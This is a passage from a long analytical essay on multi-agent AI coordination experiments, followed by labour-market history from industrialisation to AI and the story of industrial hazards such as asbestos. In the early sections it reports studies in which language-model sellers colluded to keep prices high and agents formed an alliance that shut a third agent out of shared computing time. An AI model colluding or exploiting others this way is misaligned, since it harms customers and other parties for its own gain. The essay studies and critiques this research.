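The simplest agents in his comparison don't use a language model's forecast to decide. Each asks at random with probability C/N, so with two chargers, each car asks two-sevenths of the time. On average two cars ask, exactly as many as there are chargers. The chance that at most two ask is:

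(5/7)⁷ + 7·(2/7)·(5/7)⁶ + 21·(2/7)²·(5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.68

These cars overload the chargers in about 32% of rounds. But someone has to tell them the number of cars and chargers, or at least the ratio, and the supposedly more sophisticated agents never learn that information.

The sophisticated agents start with dispositions spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose every model forecasts a 30% chance of enough room. The strongest follower of the forecast asks for a charger with probability 30%, the strongest opponent with probability 70%, and the seven agents average 50%. Any other shared forecast gives the same average, because the followers and opponents cancel out. Expected demand is therefore 3.5 cars, however many chargers the city has. Johnson reports that average demand in the tribal population stayed around three to four, even when capacity was higher.

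The table compares the simple agents with seven cars that each toss a fair coin and know nothing at all.

| Chargers for seven cars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload if each asks with probability C/7 | 26% | 32% | 35% | 36% | 36% | 34% |
| Overload if each tosses a fair coin | 94% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 6% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse with up to three chargers and better with four or more, so the ranking reverses when there are chargers for about half the agents, as in Johnson's experiment. With one charger, his tribal agents overloaded it 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% for fair coins. Much of his main result could therefore come from agents failing to adjust their demand to capacity, which has little to do with their intelligence.

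Johnson attributes the effect of tribes to their size. Seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, and he argues that this keeps demand from swinging as far as it would with a herd of seven. A simpler explanation would also fit the reversal. If all seven agents followed a single coin toss, they would overload the chargers half the time, whether there were two or five. If each tossed its own coin, they would overload two chargers 77% of the time and five chargers 6% of the time. With average demand fixed at 3.5, acting together helps when chargers are scarce because it creates more rounds in which hardly any agents ask for one.

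A system can have low overload and still use its chargers poorly. With five chargers, cars that ask to charge half the time leave at least one and a half chargers idle on average, so they avoid overload partly by charging less. Johnson also found that some agents did very well while the system failed. With one charger, the followers in the tribal population won 84% of the time. At most 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so in at least 76% of rounds they must have won by holding back while others caused an overload. A hospital monitor that wins this way avoids wasting its battery but sends no data.

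A population of different models also isn't more intelligent than a population of identical ones just because it is more complicated. Johnson chose models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, because they can run in a car or on a medical device without an internet connection. His evidence on more capable models comes from an experiment he did with a colleague.

### Larger models in the same game

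In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 experiments with commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each experiment had three or four agents and one or two units, and lasted 30 to 100 rounds. These agents knew the number of players and the capacity, and they had to give a short reason for each choice. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them that the other players were AI systems.

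With four agents and two units, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system 72.5% of the time, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku 53.8%. Four agents that tossed fair coins would have done so in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson think that similar models reason alike from the same recent history. If the bar was empty twice, they all conclude that it will be empty again. The variance of demand then grows:

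Var(A) = N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here A is the number of agents that ask, p is now the chance that any one agent asks, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the agents' choices. With four agents and p = 0.5, the variance of A is 1 if they choose independently and 2.5 if ρ is 0.5.

The larger models must have been asking too often, so correlation between their requests can't fully explain the overloads. In an overload, at least three of the four agents ask, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that at least 2.175 agents ask on average, when only two units are available.

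The rewards encourage this. Mori and Johnson told each agent to maximise its own score, but judged the group by overload. If all four agents ask at random with a probability of about 65%, none can raise its score by changing its own probability, and overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did roughly what selfish play would predict, and the larger ones did worse. All four would score more on average if each asked only half the time, but each then has an incentive to take a little more than is good for the group, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

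It is doubtful that size caused the gap, because the runs also differed in the personalities assigned to the agents and in the amount of randomness added. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may account for part of it. Personality had a large effect. In groups of three larger models with one unit, agents whose instructions described them as cautious caused overload 25% of the time, about the same as the 25.9% expected from random choice at the right rate. Trend-followers caused it 81% of the time and optimists 89%. Two short sentences of instructions thus made a difference of up to 64 points, more than three times the 19-point gap between large and small models.

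Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. If a group of four overloads in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson sorted all their agents into three classes by behaviour, and one class of 42 agents took part in overloads in an average of only 21% of rounds. That class included 19 of the 20 agents from one set of four-agent runs with larger models. If those runs produced the 72.5% figure, the two figures can't both be right, even if the other 23 agents in the class never took part in an overload.

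### Alliances at someone else's expense

Too little coordination leads to overload, but AI agents can also coordinate in ways that harm others. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 such problems in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. In one experiment, three agents sold identical goods that cost them $10 each. In each of ten rounds, they named a price and could message each other, and the cheapest seller got the sale. The researchers never told the sellers to cooperate. Competition should push the price down to about $10. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed high.

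The sellers colluded in one of five runs when given basic instructions, in none when advised to value long-term returns, and in three when given the same advice plus a patient, reward-seeking personality. Huang and colleagues suggest that collusion will become more common as agents become more capable. But this experiment varied the instructions and didn't compare weaker with stronger models. With five runs for each set of instructions, the difference between one and three could easily be due to chance.

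The suggestion is also plausible because sellers who keep prices high are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each could gain today by undercutting the others, but loses if the others retaliate. The students with high test scores were better at resisting such quick gains and at punishing players who took them. If AI agents acquire the same skill, it will help them run cartels as well as keep useful agreements.

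In another experiment, three agents called A, B and C each needed the same computer for a six-hour job and then a four-hour one. There were 20 hours at $30, then 24 hours at $150. An agent that had just finished a job could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A used this power after its first job, each time moving C ahead of B, who was already next in line. C often returned the favour and in one log described the result as "a powerful alliance". When the favours were free, A and C tended to use up all 20 cheap hours, and B couldn't afford to finish.

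Huang and colleagues classify this as a failure, which it was for B, but the rules made some failure inevitable. Without any favours, the three agents would each finish the first job after 18 hours. That would leave two cheap hours, too few for a second job, which would then cost $600 when each agent had only $500. The alliance allowed two agents to finish everything, when otherwise none would have, but it prevented B from completing its first job. Whether that is worse depends on whether one values fairness or finished work more.

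A small rule change, making each favour cost $80, led the alliance to break up sooner, and fewer trials ended with the other two shutting B out. But warnings in the instructions often failed to stop agents from exploiting one another when they still benefited from it. The abstract of a conference version, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, concludes that designers should make the rules of interaction safe because making each agent safe will not be enough.

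### Evidence that capable agents can coordinate

Mori and Johnson describe several other results that are more favourable to AI agents, or at least more mixed. In a version of the bar game by Takata and colleagues, 20 agents could move around and talk to each other. They formed social groups, and attendance settled only slightly above capacity. In another project, ECON, language models exchanged no messages but formed beliefs about what the others would do. This could work better than schemes in which they talked at length. Both results suggest that the ability to model other minds can help a group if the setting lets agents use it.

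Mori and Johnson also cite an experiment by Elif Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 played repeated two-player games. It sometimes cooperated, but it was unforgiving after a defection. Unlike the high-scoring students, who learned to take turns in the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 failed to do so. Huynh and colleagues found that models responded to incentives in the prisoner's dilemma and in public-goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. The models tended to stop cooperating as the end of a game approached. The language and wording of the instructions could affect their behavior as much as which model was playing.

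GPT-4 dates from 2023, and several of the models in Mori and Johnson's study were also old by 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best current systems would do in the same game. Newer models may well find the fair coin toss by calculation, since it takes only a few lines of algebra. But each model could gain by asking slightly more often, so whether it would stick to the coin toss depends on its motives as well as its ability to do the algebra.

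### Why the results differ, and what happens outside the laboratory

The people and the AI agents were playing different games, so the results don't show that intelligence makes people cooperate and AI agents fight. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can do well in every round, but when seven cars share two chargers, at least five have to wait. A student also knew who had cheated and could punish that person in the next round. An agent in the bar game sees only the total, and if it holds back in protest, it mostly leaves more room for the agents that asked too often.

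People don't do very well in the bar game either. Mori and Johnson cite human experiments by Chmura and Pitz in which attendance swung back and forth, often to extremes. A fair comparison would put people and models of varying ability into the same game with the same rewards. Without one, scarcity and poor information about who is to blame explain the contrast at least as well as any difference between human and artificial minds.

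People and AI agents also bring different habits to these experiments. Students who have never met still share years of practice in queueing, taking turns and resenting cheats. Language models are trained on text about these habits, but two short sentences telling them to be optimistic can override that training. They may also be much more alike than people are. Copies of the same model may all misread a traffic report in the same way at the same moment, whereas commuters' mistakes would vary. Using diverse agents could reduce that danger, though in Johnson's experiment they still did badly when units were scarce.

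The AI agents also retained less of their experience than the students did. The two groups of students began to diverge only after the first few games, and players kept what they had learned when they met a new partner. Mori and Johnson's agents saw only the last five to ten rounds, so an agent in round 90 had little more to learn from than one in round 15. Cooperation that depends on remembering a long history had little chance to develop among them.

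None of these groups had more than a few dozen members at a time, and a society differs from a small group in more than size. Researchers have begun to simulate thousands of AI agents on imitation social networks, but a larger simulation isn't necessarily more accurate. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes validation, checking that simulated behaviour matches real behaviour, as the central methodological problem for such models. The human experiments do use real people, but how people play games for an afternoon is weak evidence of how they would vote, work or fight.

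The largest omission in these experiments is that the players could almost never change the rules. Proto's students couldn't write a contract, and Johnson's experiment gave the cars no way to request a third charger from the city. Huang and colleagues found that agents with fixed roles tended to continue their tasks when conditions changed and seldom renegotiated. In a real town, drivers who found the chargers full every evening would complain, and the council might introduce bookings or a fee, like the $80 charge Huang and colleagues introduced. The time the council takes to act is part of the response time, which experiments with fixed rules can't measure in full.

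## Statistics on jobs, wages and well-being since industrialization

Unlike Johnson's electric cars, real workers can move to another town, learn a trade or vote for a different council. Census takers have recorded some of the results for more than a century, and we can use their figures to check Crawford's and Altman's claim that people have kept up with faster and faster change. The claim also assumes that change got faster, which is less obvious than it sounds.

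### How fast work has changed

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured how much the mix of American jobs has shifted since 1880. They sorted all jobs into about 20 groups, such as farming, sales and office work, and calculated each group's share of total employment at the start and end of a decade. Their measure, which they call churn, adds up the changes and ignores whether each is a rise or a fall:

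churn = Σ |share at the end − share at the start|

For example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment between 2012 and 2022, while business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%. These changes add 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points to total churn. The total counts each shift twice, as one group's loss and another's gain, so a churn of 20 points means that a tenth of employment moved from one group to another.

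Occupational churn was highest from 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, transport's fell from 15% to 8% as Americans switched from railways to cars, and office and professional work grew quickly. Churn was lowest from 1990 to 2017, as computers and the internet spread. *False Alarmism* (2017), from ITIF, a think tank that favours faster innovation, used a separate series going back to 1850 and also found that churn had fallen to a historic low.

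American jobs changed more slowly in the late twentieth century than in the middle of it. Toffler published his essay in 1965 and his book in 1970, at the end of the three decades of fastest change on record, and work then changed more slowly for nearly fifty years. He was right about the years he had lived through, but the acceleration he expected did not appear in American jobs. President Lyndon Johnson made a similar mistake. The commission on automation he set up in 1964 recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the expected disruption, but a larger share of Americans has a job now than in 1964.

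Churn has risen again since the pandemic. It was higher between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, although between 2010 and 2019 it had been among the lowest on record. The periods are not quite comparable, because most of the older figures cover ten years and the newer ones cover 12 or 14, which gives jobs more time to shift. But three extra years would not normally turn one of the lowest figures into one of the highest, so something changed around 2020.

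Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025) presented the study by Deming and colleagues as early evidence that AI is disrupting work. But Deming and colleagues think chatbots were too new to have had a visible effect, and they can't tell whether the change, which coincided with the pandemic, will last. Their best candidate for an effect of AI is an earlier decline in retail sales jobs, which fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023 while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Online shops had been using software to predict what customers want since about the middle of that decade. Those shops also created work, and the number of people who stock shelves and fill orders grew from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million.

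Churn doesn't measure changes within an occupational group. A secretary who exchanged a typewriter for a word processor in 1985 stayed in the same group, however much her day changed. Churn also leaves out the disruption of moving from a farm to a city. Deming and colleagues point out that the shift out of farming required mass migration, because most other jobs were in urban areas. Churn therefore probably understates the effects of both computers on work and tractors on people's lives.

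### How soon new technologies arrive

Another measure of speed is how long a country takes to start using an invention. Few countries recorded their first telephone or tractor, so economists estimate the date from the shape of the later growth in use. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) does this for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average delay after invention, or adoption lag, was 45 years, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

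*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. The table gives some of its averages.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
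| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Over the whole period, the lag before a technology reached other countries was about 1.1% shorter for each year later it was invented, which adds up to a two-thirds drop over a century. The fall was uneven. A steelmaking process invented in 1950 spread to other countries about as fast as the personal computer did a generation later. The lag dropped again only with the internet and mobile networks, and solar power and electric cars don't fit the trend at all.

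Even that last drop is partly a result of how the study measures lags. Its only technologies from after 1990 are mobile networks, and Fink and colleagues count people as having 4G if they live within range of a mast, whether or not they own a phone. Also, 4G appeared in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so any country that takes more than 14 years to adopt it can't be in the average yet. The lags also depend on the starting date chosen for each technology. The study dates the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although electric cars were on American roads before 1910.

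Comin and Mestieri (*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling behind in how much they use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a typical technology about half as intensively as advanced ones, although they have caught up on mobile networks.

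New technologies therefore reach most countries sooner than they did in 1900, even though the American job market was calmer in 2000 than in 1950. A shorter adoption lag does not necessarily mean faster adaptation. A country gets the benefits sooner but has less time to learn from what happened elsewhere. A government in 1920 could study forty years of other countries' experience with electricity before its own villages had electricity.

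### Output and wages in the industrial revolution

Altman bases his reassurance about jobs on the industrial revolution, so it matters how workers fared at the time, not only how their great-grandchildren did. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared what British workers produced with what they earned. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, as the pause was ending.

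Allen explains the pause in wage growth by a shortage of capital. New machines were so productive that demand for capital rose, pushing the return on it from about 10% a year to more than 20%. The owners of capital saved much of this income and used it to build more mills and railways. Eventually there was enough capital to employ everyone productively, and wages began to rise with output. On this account, workers in 1880 benefited from investment made possible by the low wages of workers in 1820, who had no say in it.

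Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer estimates and found a much smaller gap. By his figures, output per worker rose by about 16% between 1770 and 1820, and what workers could buy with their wages rose by about 12%. He also denies that employers took a growing share of the national income from workers. Allen estimates that labour's share fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, but in Crafts's estimates it rose slightly, to 60%. The increase in profits came at the expense of landowners.

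Much of the disagreement comes from using different prices. Imagine a mill hand whose pay stays the same while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread doesn't change. His employer now has to sell twice as much cloth to pay him, so his share of what the mill produces has not fallen. But he spends most of his money on bread, so he is hardly better off. Crafts uses the prices of everything Britain produced, which is right for measuring labour's share, but the cost of living is a better guide to how a family lived.

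Crafts mentions two recent series with higher estimates, in which real wages rose by 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, but he sees no good reason to prefer them. He also thinks that even a small rise was an achievement, because the British population was growing at more than 1% a year, over twice as fast as the earlier economy could have supported without wages falling. He estimates that the extra people would have cut wages by about a quarter in the earlier economy.

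Allen and Crafts agree that during early industrialization technology improved slowly by later standards. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770. In Allen's figures, the average wage did not rise between 1800 and 1830, but it rose by 1.6% a year between 1860 and 1900, when technology was improving faster. Since workers did better after change sped up, their earlier trouble can't have been mainly that technology was changing faster than they could adapt. Who owned the machines and how many people were looking for work seem to have mattered more.

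The case still only partly supports Altman's view. A boy who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before the average wage began to rise, and the average doesn't show what happened to people who lost their trade altogether, such as the handloom weavers. Many of them never saw the new jobs Altman has in mind.

### Farms and high schools

The largest change in American work was the decline of farming. Farmers and farm labourers fell from more than 40% of workers in 1880 to about 3% in 1970. Steam-powered machines made threshing more than a hundred times as productive, and tractors followed in the 1910s and 1920s. Because people can eat only so much, farms needed fewer workers even as they produced more food. Deming and colleagues calculate that farming's share of jobs fell by 20 to 25% per decade for a century, yet the decline did not leave a third of the country's workers unemployed.

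Schooling is part of the explanation. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz have traced how American towns built public high schools in the early twentieth century, mostly with local taxes. About 9% of young Americans finished high school in 1910, and about half did by 1940. With a high-school education, a farmer's children could become typists or bookkeepers, or read the manual for an electric motor.

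The spread of high schools is one of the best examples of adaptation on record. The schools had reached most of the country by 1940, just before the three decades in which work changed fastest. Parents could see that office jobs paid well and wanted their children to get them; the towns were not predicting the mechanization of farming. The expansion took about thirty years and did little for people who were already adults. The segregated South lagged behind, especially in its schools for Black children. When machines took over cotton picking after the Second World War, many of the people they replaced had never had the chance to attend high school.

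Farming also declined slowly enough, on average, that it could shrink as older workers retired and fewer young people replaced them. If people work for 45 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 22% of them retire every decade, so an occupation can shrink by a fifth in ten years without dismissing anybody. Farming shrank at roughly that rate as a share of jobs, and more slowly in actual numbers because the workforce was growing. Many farmers did lose their land, especially in the 1930s.

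### Telephone operators and their successors

Telephone exchanges changed much more abruptly. Around 1920, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for American women. An operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a board. The work grew faster than the network because every new subscriber could call all the others. AT&T, which ran most of the system, began to install mechanical switches that let customers dial their own calls. By 1940, these switches served more than half of the network.

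Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare cities that had switched with similar ones that hadn't, mainly among some 2,800 places with up to 100,000 inhabitants. In most places the company converted every telephone at once, so they could find the date in local newspapers and the company's archives.

Tracking the operators themselves was harder, because many women changed their surnames when they married and could no longer be found in the usual records. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that people had posted on a genealogy website to trace them. They matched each operator with other working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood, and compared the two groups ten years later. Operators in the cities that had switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more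 likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, but the older ones in particular tended to stop working.

The next generation did much better. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%, but the share of young women with jobs did not fall. They became typists and secretaries instead, or took lower-paid work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages had dropped significantly as employers took them on. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that hadn't employed such workers before, which suggests that employers found new work for young women once many were looking for jobs.

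This is good evidence for Altman's expectation that people find new things to do, and stronger than most because it compares places with and without the machine. It helped that operators made up only about 2% of young women's employment, so other employers could absorb them. In cities that depended on manufacturing, and during the Depression, the losses tended to outweigh the new jobs. If technology had also taken over typing and restaurant work in the same decade as telephone exchanges, young women would have had fewer jobs to move into. Some of the jobs they took have since declined too. Secretaries, typists and similar office staff fell from 5.8% of American jobs in 1990 to 2.2% now.

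### Imports from China

A more recent case involves trade rather than machines. The United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization a year later. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes the immense pressure that Chinese exports then put on American factory towns, especially those that made textiles and furniture. Economics textbooks had led many people to expect that the workers would soon move to other jobs or towns.

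In *Places versus People*, the same economists and two colleagues (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed both the towns and the individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The towns recovered their jobs, but only after 2010 and mostly outside manufacturing. The new jobs went to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American jobs, with very few going to former factory workers. The existing workers mostly stayed employed as they grew older, but did not fully recover their earnings. Autor and colleagues call this adjustment generational.

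The number of jobs in these towns more than recovered, but the share of residents with a job stayed low. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults and 6,000 jobs before its factories close, and later has 12,000 adults and 6,600 jobs. It has more jobs than before, but the share of adults in work has fallen from 60% to 55%. According to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, a summary of the same research, the job growth was concentrated among Hispanic workers and a group classed as "other", while employment of native-born Black and white workers declined.

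We can't predict from this how many jobs a new technology will destroy. When a furniture factory closes because of imports, the town loses the output as well as the work. When the factory buys a better machine, it may sell more furniture and need more people to design and deliver it. Factory job losses were also concentrated in a few places, whereas software that replaces office work would affect employers in nearly every city. This could make the losses easier to bear, since a laid-off bookkeeper would have other employers nearby, or harder, if those employers were all cutting the same jobs.

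The case is more informative about what happens after people lose their jobs, because dismissed workers face much the same problems whether the cause is imports or automation. Even in a rich country with a flexible labour market and plentiful online job advertisements, most of the affected workers had not fully recovered their earnings after more than a decade. Crawford's faster communications and transport helped goods arrive from China but seem to have done little for these workers.

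### What AI has done to jobs so far

The evidence on AI is much more recent. In an August 2026 update to their study of American employment, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they aren't describing a general loss of work.

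The 19% should be compared with the fall in the number of young telephone operators, which was far larger, so this doesn't necessarily reverse the operators' story, in which established workers suffered and the young adjusted. Feigenbaum and Gross could find out what young people did instead of becoming operators, but nobody can yet do the same for those affected by AI. The old pattern is holding if people who would have become junior programmers are now working as nurses or electricians, but not if they are out of work or in jobs with no prospects. Employers could also have cut junior posts for reasons other than AI, such as having hired too many people during the pandemic.

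Other research has found smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported in 2025 that chatbots had made practically no difference to earnings or recorded hours among Danish workers in occupations where the tools had spread widely. However, their data end in 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Denmark also has fewer young people in the kind of technology company that adopted these tools first. An early null result is consistent both with the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe and with a fast change soon afterward.

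Firms are adopting AI quickly for a technology of this kind. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they were using it rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to August 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in under five years, between eight and nine years after ChatGPT appeared. Electricity powered half of American factory capacity about four decades after Edison's light bulb. But the two figures measure different things. A firm may count as an AI user because one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, whereas a factory that had electrified half its capacity had bought motors and often rearranged the building.

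In 2024, Deming and colleagues used the slow spread of steam and electricity to argue that AI's effects on work would also unfold over many decades. This was a reasonable inference from a small number of cases. But steam and electricity needed new engines, wires and buildings wherever they were used, while people already have much of the equipment AI needs. The delay will be shorter this time if it came mostly from construction, but may not be if it came mostly from reorganising work.

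### Happiness and the pace of change

Toffler's claim that rapid change overwhelms most people is about their minds, so data on jobs and wages can't settle it. Surveys of happiness come closer. In the 1940s, American pollsters began asking people how happy they were, and the economist Richard Easterlin collected the early results in 1974. The share who called themselves very happy was roughly four in ten in 1946, a little over half in 1957, and a little over four in ten again by 1970. American work was changing fastest in these years. Happiness rose for a decade and then slipped back, whereas it should have fallen throughout if rapid change overwhelmed most people.

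The General Social Survey has included a similar question since it began in 1972. For more than forty years, about a third of Americans said they were very happy, with no large trend. In 2021 the figure dropped to 19%, the lowest the survey had recorded. The pandemic, then in its second year, is a more obvious cause than technology. The survey had also moved from home interviews to mostly online responses, and people tend to present themselves as happier when interviewed in person.

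The long flat stretch is a weaker test of Toffler's prediction than it looks. He predicted distress from accelerating change, but measured by churn, work was changing more slowly in those years than before, so the flat results don't show that accelerating change is harmless. The earlier polls are a better test because they cover years of high churn, and they count against his claim in the 1965 essay that most people would become increasingly disoriented.

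The national happiness averages don't rule out the smaller claim in his book, about "millions" of people. There were over 130 million American adults in 1970, so four million would have been about 3%, too few to move a national average noticeably. A happiness question also measures something broader than disorientation. People consider their marriage and health when they answer, and they may compare themselves with neighbours living through the same changes.

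People express more worry in polls that ask directly about technology. In a 2018 survey of ten advanced and emerging economies, which Deming and colleagues cite, most people expected automation to replace existing jobs and increase inequality. The public-relations firm Edelman found in its 2020 survey that 61% of people across 28 countries thought technology was changing too fast. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

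The timing of the ten-country survey makes it hard to treat such answers as a measure of how fast things were changing. In the United States, at least, the survey came at the end of the most stable period for jobs since 1880. Either people were worried by newspaper reports, including a much-cited estimate that computers put nearly half of American jobs at risk, or they were noticing changes that occupational statistics miss, such as how phones had changed their evenings. The polls don't show which. They do show that a majority can think technology is moving too fast while most of the same people report being reasonably happy, so disliking the pace is not the breakdown that Toffler described.

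### When a town recovers and its workers don't

The young women who became typists and the new arrivals in the old furniture towns had not yet committed themselves to the jobs that disappeared. Labour markets adjust largely through newcomers taking other work, which does them little harm but doesn't help the people already in a shrinking occupation. How many of those people lose their jobs depends on how fast the occupation shrinks compared with how fast its members retire.

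A hypothetical occupation has 1,000 members, with ages spread evenly over a 45-year working life, and has to shrink to 500. Nobody chooses to leave before retirement, and employers hire newcomers only if more people retire than the cuts require.

| Years taken to halve | Members who retire | Members who lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 667 | 0 |
| 20 | 444 | 56 |
| 10 | 222 | 278 |
| 5 | 111 | 389 |
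| 3 | 67 | 433 |

If the change takes thirty years, the occupation can still take on 167 new recruits. If it takes three, more than four in ten of its members lose their jobs. The table overstates dismissals because real workers also change occupations by choice. Telephone operators did so very often, which reduced the harm in their case. But the table shows why Cunningham and colleagues expect fast adjustment to hurt more, and why the decline of farming is a poor guide to what would happen if AI eliminated an occupation's jobs in a few years.

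The length of a working life is also one of the fixed delays that mattered so much in the model of open problems, since faster computers don't make people retire sooner. Better teaching tools might help a 50-year-old bookkeeper learn a new trade, and if so, Crawford's argument would apply to her as well as to her children. But the factory workers who competed with China had more access to information than any earlier generation of displaced workers, and most still didn't regain their old earnings.

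The usual statistics make this easy to overlook. The number of jobs in the exposed towns had fully recovered by 2019, but economists had to follow individual people through twenty years of records to find out what had happened to the former factory workers.

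## Case histories of industrial hazards, epidemics and nuclear weapons

Crawford's claim that people have become better at adapting rests partly on the cases of two industrial poisons, and two cases can't establish a trend. More cases, each with a date for the first credible warning, can show whether response times have shortened and whether any gain came from quicker detection or quicker action.

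### Five industrial hazards

The table adds asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer) to Crawford's examples of matches and radium paint. Few bans are worldwide, so each ban date is for one large country or group of countries.

| Hazard | First use | First credible warning | Effective ban | Years from first use to ban | Years from warning to ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
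| White phosphorus matches | 1830 | 1845 | 1912 (United States) | 82 | 67 |
| Asbestos | 1879 | 1898 | 1999 (Britain) | 120 | 101 |
| Radium paint | 1914 | 1925 | about 1970 (fell out of use) | 56 | 45 |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1925 | 1996 (United States) | 73 | 71 |
| CFCs | 1928 | 1974 | 1996 (rich countries) | 68 | 22 |

The intervals show hardly any trend when measured from first use. When they are measured from the warning, CFCs stand out, but the other four cases show no clear downward trend.

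Crawford's dates for matches are right for the United States, where Congress imposed a prohibitive tax on white phosphorus matches in 1912. But Finland had banned them in 1872, only 27 years after a Viennese doctor described the disease that destroyed match workers' jaws. Comparing Finland's response to matches with the United States' response to leaded petrol could suggest that response times have more than doubled.

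Radium paint is harder to date, and Crawford admits that he couldn't find out exactly when it disappeared. The women who painted luminous watch dials fell ill because they shaped their brushes with their lips and swallowed the paint. Doctors connected the disease with the work in 1924 and 1925, and the use of lips to shape brushes largely ended within a few years. Nearly all the bone cancers later traced to dial painting were in women who had started the work before then. If the end of this habit counts as the remedy, the response took about 13 years instead of 56. That makes Crawford's case stronger than he claimed, although the change came too late for the women who had already swallowed radium.

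The end date matters just as much for the newer hazards. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, so the worldwide response took 98 years from first use. Developing countries had until 2010 to give up CFCs, which makes that response 82 years long, the same as for matches in the United States.

A list of bans also makes recent responses look quicker than they were, because it leaves out responses that are still going on. If scientists discovered a hazard in 1990, it can appear in a list drawn up in 2026 only if the ban took 36 years or less. PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals in non-stick pans and firefighting foam, have been in use since the 1940s, and most countries still allow many of them.

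### A century of asbestos

Asbestos was the slowest case in the table, although the warning came early. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that in 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported injuries to workers' lungs, and a medical inspector who examined the dust under a microscope found sharp, glass-like particles. A year later, a London doctor saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked his story. In 1906, a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile mills. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers because of the danger.

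Britain introduced the world's first controls on asbestos dust in 1931, after a government study of 363 workers found lung scarring in two-thirds of those employed for 20 years or more. That date could count as the end of the response time, but the rules, like New York's early reform of accident law, existed long before they were effective. The authorities brought only two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, leaving out the builders and insulation workers who used the product and often breathed in more dust than those who made it.

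Part of the delay came from the disease itself. Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40. By the time a study shows that the dust of 1930 was deadly, factories have become cleaner, and their owners can say that the dust of 1960 is safe. Nobody can prove them wrong until a few more decades have passed. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in the evidence the "latency lacuna". Faster technology does little to shorten it.

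But the time it took to detect the harm explains only part of the century-long delay. Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but Britain didn't ban it until 1999. Asbestos was cheap and still profitable, and the industry's cartels worked to keep substitutes from spreading. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993, could have prevented about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims by banning it in 1965. Britain still had about 3,000 deaths a year from asbestos cancers in the 1990s.

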